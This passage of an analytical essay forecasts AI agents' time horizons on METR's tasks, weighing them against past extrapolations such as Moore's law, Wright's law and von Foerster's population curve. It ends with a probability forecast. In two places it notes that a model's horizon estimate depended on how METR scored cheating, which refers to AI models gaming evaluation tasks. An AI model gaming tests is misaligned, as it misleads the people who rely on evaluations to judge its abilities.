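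Agents can also be useful even when their 80% horizon is short. Infobae reports that in an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Researchers can use an agent that often fails, as long as they notice the failures and can easily try again.

### Is the gap widening?

Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implies. If so, the horizon on real work is falling further behind the benchmark horizon, and the forecast dates for real work move back by much more than a fixed delay.

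OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents in October therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks than agents in March had on tasks half as long. At success rates of around 25% to 35%, the length of task that agents could handle more than doubled in seven months.

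METR's equation gives more detail. The table's figures come from a separate curve for each month, which passes through that month's two rates at the logarithmic midpoints of their ranges (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

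In the bottom row, the 80% horizon barely grew, as Naam says. The match with his 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. In the other two rows, the doubling time on real work was much closer to the 3.6 months reported for METR's suite.

The 40-hour horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times the 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the shorter one lags by about 15 months. However, 18 times is also the top of the range for the difference in completion time between contractors and people who know the code, so the whole gap could come from whose time is used to measure task length.

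The 80% horizon lags because October's curve is flatter than March's, but this flattening may not be real. Both of OpenAI's ranges start at two hours or more, so the 80% horizon lies far outside the data, and small errors in the success rates can change it a lot. METR's own 80% horizons had a similar problem, and Barry found that a curve with the same steepness for every model predicted held-out results best. If the March and October curves have the same steepness, OpenAI's horizon doubled every 3.5 months at every success rate, as fast as on the benchmark.

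The flattening may also be real without reflecting the models' ability. Impossible requests and broken tools limit the success rate however good the model is. As models improve, these cases make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so the success rate on short tasks stops rising while the rate on long tasks continues to climb. The 80% horizon then stalls even though the models are still improving at the same pace. The stall still matters to someone who wants to delegate work without checking it, because a failed request wastes time whatever caused it.

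OpenAI warns of an error in the other direction, since some of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If monitoring made up 20% of the tasks of a certain length and code for running finished models made up the rest, agents would succeed 36% of the time at the success rates OpenAI reports for these two kinds of work. If monitoring's share grew to 60%, the rate would rise to 57% with no improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also hide progress, if researchers gave better agents harder tasks. In OpenAI's September data, researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks over the year.

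The dates depend heavily on how a forecaster interprets the flattening. With separate curves, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks starts at 16 minutes in October 2026, doubles every 19 months and reaches a working month in 2041. With equally steep curves, it starts at 28 minutes, doubles every 3.5 months and reaches a working month in spring 2029.

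## How earlier extrapolations in computing and technology turned out

Forecasts that agents will complete a working month of real research by 2029 or by 2041 both assume that growth will follow its past pattern for years to come. Forecasters have made the same assumption about many other technologies. The famous cases make the method look more reliable than it is, because people forget the trends that stopped. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* agrees that exponential trends are surprisingly common, but quotes writers who extend them to "technical progress" in general and to almost every part of medicine.

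### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the most economical number of components on a chip had doubled every year since 1959. He forecast from a handful of data points that the yearly doubling would continue for ten more years, from about 64 components to 65,000, and he was roughly right.

In 1975 Moore attributed the growth to larger chips, finer features and layouts that wasted less space. Engineers had nearly run out of space to save, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two. Over a decade, that change reduces total growth by a factor of 32. The best-known success in technology forecasting therefore includes a halving of the growth rate, which Moore predicted by examining the causes of growth instead of extending the curve.

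The two-year pace then lasted for decades. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021. That is 24.6 doublings in 50 years, or one every 24 months, though the pace varied. In 2015 Intel said its own pace had slowed to about two and a half years.

People also use the name "Moore's law" for other rates. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for information technology, gives a doubling time of 18 months. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives two years for the number of transistors and 18 months for computing speed. Over ten years, doubling every two years produces 32-fold growth, while doubling every 18 months produces about 100-fold growth, so anyone who picks the version afterwards can make the law's record look better than it was.

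The chip industry also worked to keep Moore's law going. From the 1990s until 2016, chipmakers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would require and when. A supplier of lenses or chemicals could aim for the same date as everyone else. AI developers have no such shared plan for time horizons, so the long life of Moore's law is weaker evidence that METR's trend will continue than it first appears.

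### Why clock speeds stalled

For 30 years, transistors ran faster as they shrank. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 how this could happen without chips overheating. The power a transistor uses is proportional to C · V² · f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how many times a second it switches. If engineers shrink every length to 0.7 times its old value and lower the voltage in proportion, C falls to 0.7 times its old value, V² falls to about 0.5 times, and f can rise to 1.4 times. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the chip produces no more heat per square millimetre.

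By the mid-2000s engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because the transistors would have leaked too much current when switched off. At a fixed voltage, the same shrinking leaves the power per transistor unchanged (0.7 × 1 × 1.4 is about 1) and doubles the heat per square millimetre. So chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

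Intel's clock speeds rose from 5 megahertz in 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every 2.8 years. Extending that trend gives more than 350 gigahertz for early 2023, when Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 6 gigahertz. Transistor counts kept rising at close to their old pace. A forecaster in 2004 who correctly predicted transistor counts and used them to predict how fast an ordinary program would run would have greatly overestimated its speed. Naam argues that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on benchmarks is diverging in the same way from what they can do in real work.

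### Hindcasts for 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues included every technology for which they found suitable data, rather than choosing famous cases. They collected between 10 and 39 years of cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. For each year in a series, they fitted a formula to only the earlier data and compared its forecasts with the actual later costs, a procedure called hindcasting.

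"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" tested six formulas for forecasting the cost of technologies. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially over time. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. It says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind.

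The typical error was larger for forecasts further into the future, but it stayed moderate. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

Moore's and Wright's laws give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production. If x grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when one law overestimates progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

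The two laws give different forecasts once production stops growing at its usual rate. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, and production doubles every three years. Both laws forecast a fall of about 7% a year. If production slows to a doubling every six years, Wright's law forecasts a fall of less than 4% a year, while Moore's still forecasts 7%. The data on the 62 technologies can't show which law forecasts better after a slowdown, because they include too few cases in which production stopped growing exponentially. A forecaster of time horizons has the same choice between extending the horizon by date and extending it by an input such as training compute.

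The hindcasts are also evidence against complicated curves. A formula by the economist William Nordhaus, which combined the two laws, fitted past costs well but made large and erratic errors on later ones, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the main comparison. Another formula with an extra parameter did worse than Wright's law at long range, probably because it also fitted the past data too closely. A forecaster who adds a term for superexponential growth to a short series runs the same risk.

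### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond asked how large an error a forecaster should expect. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year y changes by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate. After a year of poor progress, the technology tends to continue at its average pace from its new position rather than return to its old trend line. The best forecast therefore starts from the latest value, not from a line fitted through all the data.

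If the forecaster estimates μ and K from m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is:

K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the last bracket comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift, and it is the larger term when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for uncertainty in K and matters only when m is small.

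To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes. Errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, seemingly because shocks are correlated and a good year tends to follow a good year. With a correlation parameter of 0.63, the model matched the errors well. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress tended to be slower than forecast.

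The study started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no significant improvement. One was nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have made this selection, because it uses the whole cost series, including later years. The results therefore describe how well extrapolation works for technologies that did keep improving.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test on enough technologies. This supports fitting METR's trend to all the years since 2019, although the faster trend since 2024 predicted the horizons of 2026 better. Most of Farmer and Lafond's data are costs of chemicals, where structural breaks like the arrival of reasoning models may be rarer. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds such a break in the cost of space launches, which since about 2010 has fallen faster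 for each increase in the total mass launched.

### What the formula implies for time horizons

METR's series covers about seven yearly changes, and the horizon doubled roughly twice a year over that period. The noise is harder to estimate. Across the four horizons from Lee's list, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, growth departed from a steady pace by about one doubling a year. But that estimate uses only three changes, and the formula's expected error is infinite at m = 3.

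The table uses m = 7, K = one doubling and a drift of two doublings a year, and it starts from GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours in September 2026. An error of "a factor of 6" means the true horizon could easily be six times longer or shorter than the forecast.

| Years ahead | Forecast horizon | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 hours | a factor of 2.5 | a factor of 2.5 |
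| 3 | 2,560 hours | a factor of 6 | a factor of 9 |
| 5 | 41,000 hours | a factor of 12 | a factor of 25 |

These factors are large, but because growth is fast, they produce only modest errors in dates. A horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) is 5.6 doublings away, which gives a date in mid-2029. With correlated shocks, the typical error at that distance is about three doublings, or a year and a half in either direction.

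The true error could be larger. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. DNA sequencing had both the fastest fall in cost and the most scatter. Their fitted relationship would give time horizons a K of about 1.5 doublings, which would make every error in doublings 50% larger. However, time horizons grow faster than any technology in their data, so this estimate extends the relationship beyond the range they studied.

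The forecast error could also be smaller, because much of the scatter in METR's series is probably measurement error. A mistake in measuring one model's horizon doesn't change the next model's ability, so it doesn't accumulate like a real shock. But starting from the latest measured horizon, as Farmer and Lafond do with costs, would carry that model's measurement error into the forecast. The average horizon of several recent models would be a better starting point. Testing more models from the same seven years would do little to improve the estimate of the drift, because in a random walk that estimate depends only on the first and last points.

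### Solar power and forecasts of levelling off

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) concludes from earlier studies that performance improves exponentially over the long term in many technologies. Noise can make a short stretch of an exponential trend look like an S-curve, but the levelling-off doesn't last. The exponential trend describes the best performance of a technology as a whole, so one generation of products can reach its limit while the next continues the trend.

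Forecasts that assume growth will level off can be too low, as they were for solar power. For years, the International Energy Agency's main outlooks projected that the world would install roughly the same amount of solar capacity each year, but annual installations rose from about 40 gigawatts in 2014 to around 600 in 2024. Even the agency's high-renewables scenario, which Farmer and Lafond cite, had solar panels supplying 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, up from 11% in an earlier estimate. Solar's share rose from less than 1% in 2014 to about 7% in 2024, and at that growth rate it would pass 16% around 2028.

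But extending the exponential also failed. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades, and Farmer and Lafond calculated that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if that growth continued. They presented this as a simple extrapolation without reliable error estimates, and warned that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does. Electricity accounts for about 40% of energy use, so solar's 7% share of electricity in 2024 was roughly 3% of all energy, less than half of what the extrapolation required by then. Growth slowed, but much later and more gently than the agency had assumed.

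Official forecasts are sometimes too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the US were too low by about a factor of three, according to Farmer and Lafond.

### Superexponential growth in computing

The best evidence for superexponential growth in a technology, where doubling times shrink, comes from information technology. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six long data series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. They rejected exponential growth at a constant rate in all six but couldn't reject superexponential growth, which made them question whether the past trends were sustainable.

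The bend is gentle and took over a century of data to detect. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation for spans of up to about 50 years. METR's series covers only seven years, although it contains about 16 doublings, as many as Moore's law produced in three decades. The long computing series also span several technologies, from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes to transistors. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from switching to technologies that improve faster, and nobody can tell from the curve when the next switch will happen.

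### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the past two thousand years. With N as the population and t as the year, their curve was:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

On this curve, the population becomes infinite in late 2026, and each doubling takes about half of the time left until then. The three gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

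Their explanation was that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might solve more problems and grow faster still. Animals compete for limited food, so crowding slows their growth. Arguments that AI research will accelerate itself have a similar structure, with better AI in place of more people.

The curve's predictions looked remarkably accurate for more than 30 years, until about 1993, and textbooks cited the curve at face value into the 1980s, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

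| Year | Hyperbola (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

The population growth rate began falling long before the population dropped below von Foerster's curve. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after von Foerster's paper came out. The hyperbola required growth of 1.5% a year in 1960 and 3% in 1993, but actual growth peaked at a little over 2% and then fell. The population stayed above the curve for another three decades only because it had started above it and grown faster at first. A time horizon could likewise remain on a superexponential curve for a while after its growth had stopped accelerating.

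Testing the method on earlier data would not have exposed the problem. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the same date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The date seemed to become more certain over a thousand years, but the same mechanism was at work throughout that period. The date was also less certain than their error estimate implied. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a hyperbola with a slightly higher exponent and a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

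The forecast failed because people had fewer children. Cooperation and invention kept making life better, but better lives no longer led to more births, and the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed halving it. MacEachern writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that it is unclear whether von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, meant the paper as a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick.

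Critics objected that the population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). But the hyperbola's doubling time would not have fallen to nine months until mid-2025, more than 30 years after the actual population began to fall behind the curve.

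## How earlier extrapolations of AI progress turned out

Von Foerster's population curve took more than 30 years to fail. Forecasts of AI progress often resolve within a year or two, so a record of their accuracy already exists for computing power, benchmark scores and time horizons.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

The closest precedent for a doubling time of three or four months is OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. OpenAI estimated the number of operations used to train 15 well-known systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Where a publication gave enough detail, OpenAI multiplied the operations per training example by the number of examples. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of processors by the training time and the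 speed of each processor, usually assuming they ran at a third of their maximum speed. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed to within 10%.

Compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, so a twofold or threefold error in one estimate hardly affected the slope. The measurement was sound, and the trend was longer than the fast trend in time horizons since 2024.

OpenAI did not say when the trend would end. It thought growth could continue for several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident of a slowdown in the short term. One reason was that the largest training runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". But if compute grew tenfold a year and chips did not get much cheaper, the cost would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in little more than five years.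 Within two months of OpenAI's publication, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the trend would quickly become unaffordable.

Growth slowed almost immediately. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found less than one doubling in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. Epoch AI later used a larger set of models and measured a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months, as in the original trend, gives a total about 140 times larger than doubling every 5.7 months.

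OpenAI's own history of the period suggests why the pace couldn't last. Before 2012, researchers rarely trained AI on graphics chips. They then began using one to eight chips, moved up to 10 to 100, and later found ways to use far more at once. Spending can easily grow that fast while it is still small. Hilton expects the boost from reinforcement learning to fade too, because spending on it also started low.

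### The 2021 benchmark contest

While OpenAI's trend overestimated the growth of compute, forecasters were underestimating how well models would perform. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at UC Berkeley, set up a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

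When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% that month. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Progress was slower than they expected on only one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could correctly label pictures altered to fool them.

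The forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly early. He and his coauthors had made their own estimate in the paper that introduced MATH. They extended the trend in accuracy against model size and estimated that a score of 40% would take a model with about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Minerva had 5.4 × 10¹¹. Google had trained it on a large collection of mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers. An extrapolation based on model size alone couldn't account for these improvements.

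Participants in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute also predicted slower progress than occurred. Subject experts expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

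### Predicting scores from compute

Benchmark scores are easier to predict when the forecaster knows how much compute a model will use and averages over many tasks. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) fitted scores to training compute, then predicted the scores of models trained with ten times as much. The predictions missed by an average of 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks in the wider BIG-Bench collection.

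This favours measures that combine many tasks, such as time horizons and the ECI, over forecasts of when AI will manage one particular job. However, it tests only a short extrapolation, since a tenfold increase in compute takes about 20 months if compute grows fourfold a year. A forecaster who needs a date must also predict how fast compute will grow, and extending OpenAI's 2018 trend would have got that wrong.

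*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) predicted models' general ability from their release dates, then converted it into benchmark scores. It forecast that at the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and agents with a simple scaffold would score 54%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81% in November 2025, and over 70% even with a very simple scaffold. The forecast was slightly too high for the best agents but much too low for those with a simple scaffold, because newer models depended less on elaborate software around them.

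### METR's line after March 2025

METR's trend can be tested on every model released after the study that introduced it. The table projects forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. It uses the two doubling times from the revised paper by Kwa and colleagues, 207 days for the whole period and 143 days for the 2024 models alone.

| Model | Release date | Long-run trend (hours) | 2024 trend (hours) | Measured or reported (hours) |
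|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | November 2025 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.6 | 4.0 | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.8 | 7.1 | about 16 |
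| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6.3 | 15 | about 40 |

The figure for GPT-5.2 comes from Lee's remark that Opus 4.6 doubled it. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, gives roughly 16 hours for Mythos, the limit of what METR considered reliable at the time. The last figure is the work week that Faisal reports.

For the first nine months, the long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, stayed close to the measured horizons. GPT-5 was less than half a doubling above it, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max was even closer. There was little reason in METR's chart to doubt the trend until METR added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025. Even then, the lower end of that model's confidence interval was 1 hour 49 minutes, below both trends, as METR (2026) stressed. By September 2026, the reported horizon was 2.7 doublings above the long-run trend and 1.5 above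 the faster one.

That is more than measurement error can easily explain. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the comparison. The task suite changed twice, and each change could have raised the newest horizons relative to the oldest. But GPT-6 Astra would still be above both trends if its true horizon were 20 hours, half the reported figure.

Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval for the long-run doubling time was also too narrow to serve as a forecast range. Even its fast end, a doubling every 166 days, gives a horizon of only 10 hours for September 2026. The random-walk formula that Farmer and Lafond tested on other technologies gives a more realistic range. With data on six yearly changes and noise of one doubling a year, the typical error after 18 months is about 1.8 doublings, so an error of 2.7 doublings is large but not extraordinary.

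The record has gaps, especially in mid-2026. By August, METR had no time horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating. So we can't tell whether the horizon grew steadily between April and September or mostly in one jump.

### A forecast that lasted a month

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, based mainly on the long-run trend. In February, she wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that it already felt "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach her median.

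Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but she now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. From 12 hours, that requires three doublings, or one every three and a half months.

Her second reason to expect fast growth was that long projects are easier to divide up than short ones. Splitting an hour of debugging between several people would only slow it down, because each step depends on the last, but a team can work on different parts of a month-long project at the same time. Most projects that take a person years may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others.

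Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggested that the calendar time a large team needs might measure a task's difficulty better than the time one person needs. The two times are similar for METR's shorter tasks but could diverge quickly for longer ones. If they do, the time horizon, which is based on one person working alone, would start growing superexponentially at about the length it had reached in early 2026. Cotra doubted the strongest version of this argument because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on. Dividing a six-month project into parts that people could do without that understanding might itself take two months.

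The 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra matched the 80th percentile of her first forecast, made in January, so that forecast was probably too low, though not wildly. The revised forecast may prove slightly too high. The horizon grew from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, which is one doubling every four months, with no sign of the bend that Cunningham's suggestion implies. If it doubles every 3.6 months from then on, it will be about 84 hours at the end of December.

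Cotra also predicted that METR would struggle to write tasks that could measure horizons through the end of the year. METR did publish a suite with longer tasks in November.

### AI 2027 and the expert panel

Two other forecasts of METR's 80% horizon missed in opposite directions. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, came with a superexponential curve that reached four hours at the end of that year. When METR measured 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August, a commenter on tdo's post called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model released in 2025 would catch up. No 2025 model did, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour. Mythos came close to four hours that spring, a few months behind the curve.

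Another commenter pointed out that *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out. It predicted 85% by the end of August 2025, but the best model had reached 75% by then, a gain about half as large as predicted.

When the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, it estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later revised this to "more like 75%". The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress stayed at 65% of the predicted pace throughout, the coder would arrive in March 2028. At 75%, it would arrive in November 2027. A constant ratio is doubtful, though, because the scenario has AI speeding up its own development.

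The Forecasting Research Institute collected judgments from a panel instead of fitting a curve. The panel's median forecasts for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 were about 3 to 3.5 hours, which was probably too low. Mythos had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May, and Naam puts Mythos's horizon at four hours, above both medians. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon, as for Claude Opus 4.5, it is about four hours, or ten hours if the ratio is a quarter, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

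### Which errors recur

We can compare forecasts of such different things by how many months early or late each milestone came. For OpenAI's compute trend, the milestone in the table is ten more doublings of the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this took until about the start of 2025.

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected | Reached | Error in the forecast |
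|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trend extended (2018) | ten more doublings | 2021 | about early 2025 | about 4 years too early |
| Steinhardt's contest (2021) | about 50% on MATH | mid-2025 | June 2022 | 3 years too late |
| Expert tournament (2022) | Olympiad gold | 2030 | July 2025 | about 5 years too late |
| METR's long-run trend (March 2025) | 50% horizon of 40 hours | March 2028 | September 2026 | 18 months too late |
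| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | 80% horizon of 4 hours | December 2025 | spring 2026 | about 4 months too early |
| Cotra (January 2026) | 50% horizon of 24 hours | December 2026 | by September 2026 | at least 3 months too late |
| Expert panel (2026) | 80% horizon of about 3 hours | December 2026 | May 2026 | 7 months too late |

Most forecasts of benchmark performance were too low. The table is a small selection of well-known forecasts, though, and its last four rows aren't independent, because their outcomes all depended on the same few 2026 models. The errors look smaller for recent forecasts partly because those covered shorter periods.

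Extrapolating from the recent trend has worked better in some cases than in others. After 2018, compute grew more slowly than its recent trend predicted, but faster than the two-year doubling that OpenAI found for the decades before 2012. For time horizons, the fast trend of 2024 predicted 2026 better than the long-run trend did, though it was still too slow. One difference is that a limit on spending slows compute directly, whereas horizons also grow through better training methods. This doesn't guarantee that the current pace will last, since the fast compute trend had also held for about six years.

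Forecasts of AI's practical effects, by contrast, have often been too optimistic. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random half. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, while economists expected a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. The models of that period were slightly above METR's long-run trend, so people could have forecast the models' time horizons correctly and still misjudged how the models would affect this kind of work.

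The sample was small, the tools have improved greatly since, and at least one later forecast of a practical effect was too low. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic. METR's study then found a roughly twofold speed-up, though its uncertainty range included 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. thezvi puts this result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, even though the scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred on both benchmarks in 2025.

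## Stating a forecast that can be checked

Anyone can mark Cotra's January forecast right or wrong because she named a measure, a number and a date. A forecast of time horizons needs more detail than that, since METR has changed its task suite twice and its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. For example:

*By 30 June 2027, METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours for a publicly released model, measured on TH2 or its successor, with cheating counted as failure. Probability: 42%, assuming no deliberate slowdown.*

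The milestone is 160 hours, or four work weeks, which is slightly less than the 167 hours METR counts as a month. Anyone can check the forecast on the web page where METR keeps its current estimates. The forecast refers to the central estimate, because the upper end of a confidence interval could pass 160 hours much earlier. If METR stops publishing horizons, or reports that its task suite can't measure a horizon that long, the forecast is void. Without that rule, a forecaster who expected slow progress could be judged correct just because METR ran out of hard tasks.

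The forecast here is for the date METR publishes a horizon, which is often weeks or months after the model release date used in trend lines. The calculation therefore starts on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published their update, and assumes that future delays will be similar. The starting horizon is 40 hours, based on the work week that Faisal reports second-hand for GPT-6 Astra. A serious forecast should use METR's exact estimate instead. If that estimate were 30 hours, every date below would be 0.4 doublings later, or about six weeks at the current pace.

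### Weighting the curves

Going from 40 to 160 hours takes two doublings, and going from 40 to 2,000 hours, a working year, takes 5.6. The table shows how long this takes on three curves.

| Curve | Weight | 160 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 50% | 7.2 months (June 2027) | 20 months (July 2028) |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less | 20% | 6.8 months (June 2027) | 16 months (March 2028) |
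| Doubles every 7 months | 30% | 14 months (January 2028) | 40 months (March 2030) |

The weights are judgments. The first curve gets the most because it continues the latest reported trend. The slowest curve, which uses the long-run pace that Kwa and colleagues measured, gets 30% because *METR Time Horizons* gives a specific reason to expect that pace to return, which is that the boost from reinforcement learning will run out. The superexponential curve gets 20% because AI does seem to be speeding up research, although this curve and the first fit past horizons almost equally well. Hilton would give the superexponential curve much less weight, and the AI Futures Project would give it much more.

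The first two curves reach a horizon of 160 hours less than two weeks apart, 2,000 hours four months apart, and 125 working years 19 months apart. For the 160-hour milestone, the pace of growth matters far more than the shape of the curve, since the seven-month curve reaches it almost seven months after the other two.

### Allowing for error

Even if one of these curves is right, METR's published horizon won't fall exactly on it. Progress is uneven, by about one doubling a year in the random-walk estimate, and each horizon also has its own measurement error. Suppose these errors together have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 doubling in June 2027 and 1.5 doublings in June 2028. By the end of June 2027, the seven-month curve predicts 1.05 doublings. The horizon would have to come out 0.95 standard deviations above that to reach 160 hours, which has a probability of 17%.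 The same calculation for the other curves gives:

| Curve | Weight | 160 hours by June 2027 | 2,000 hours by June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 50% | 51% | 43% |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 20% | 56% | 87% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 30% | 17% | 3% |
| Weighted total | | 42% | 40% |

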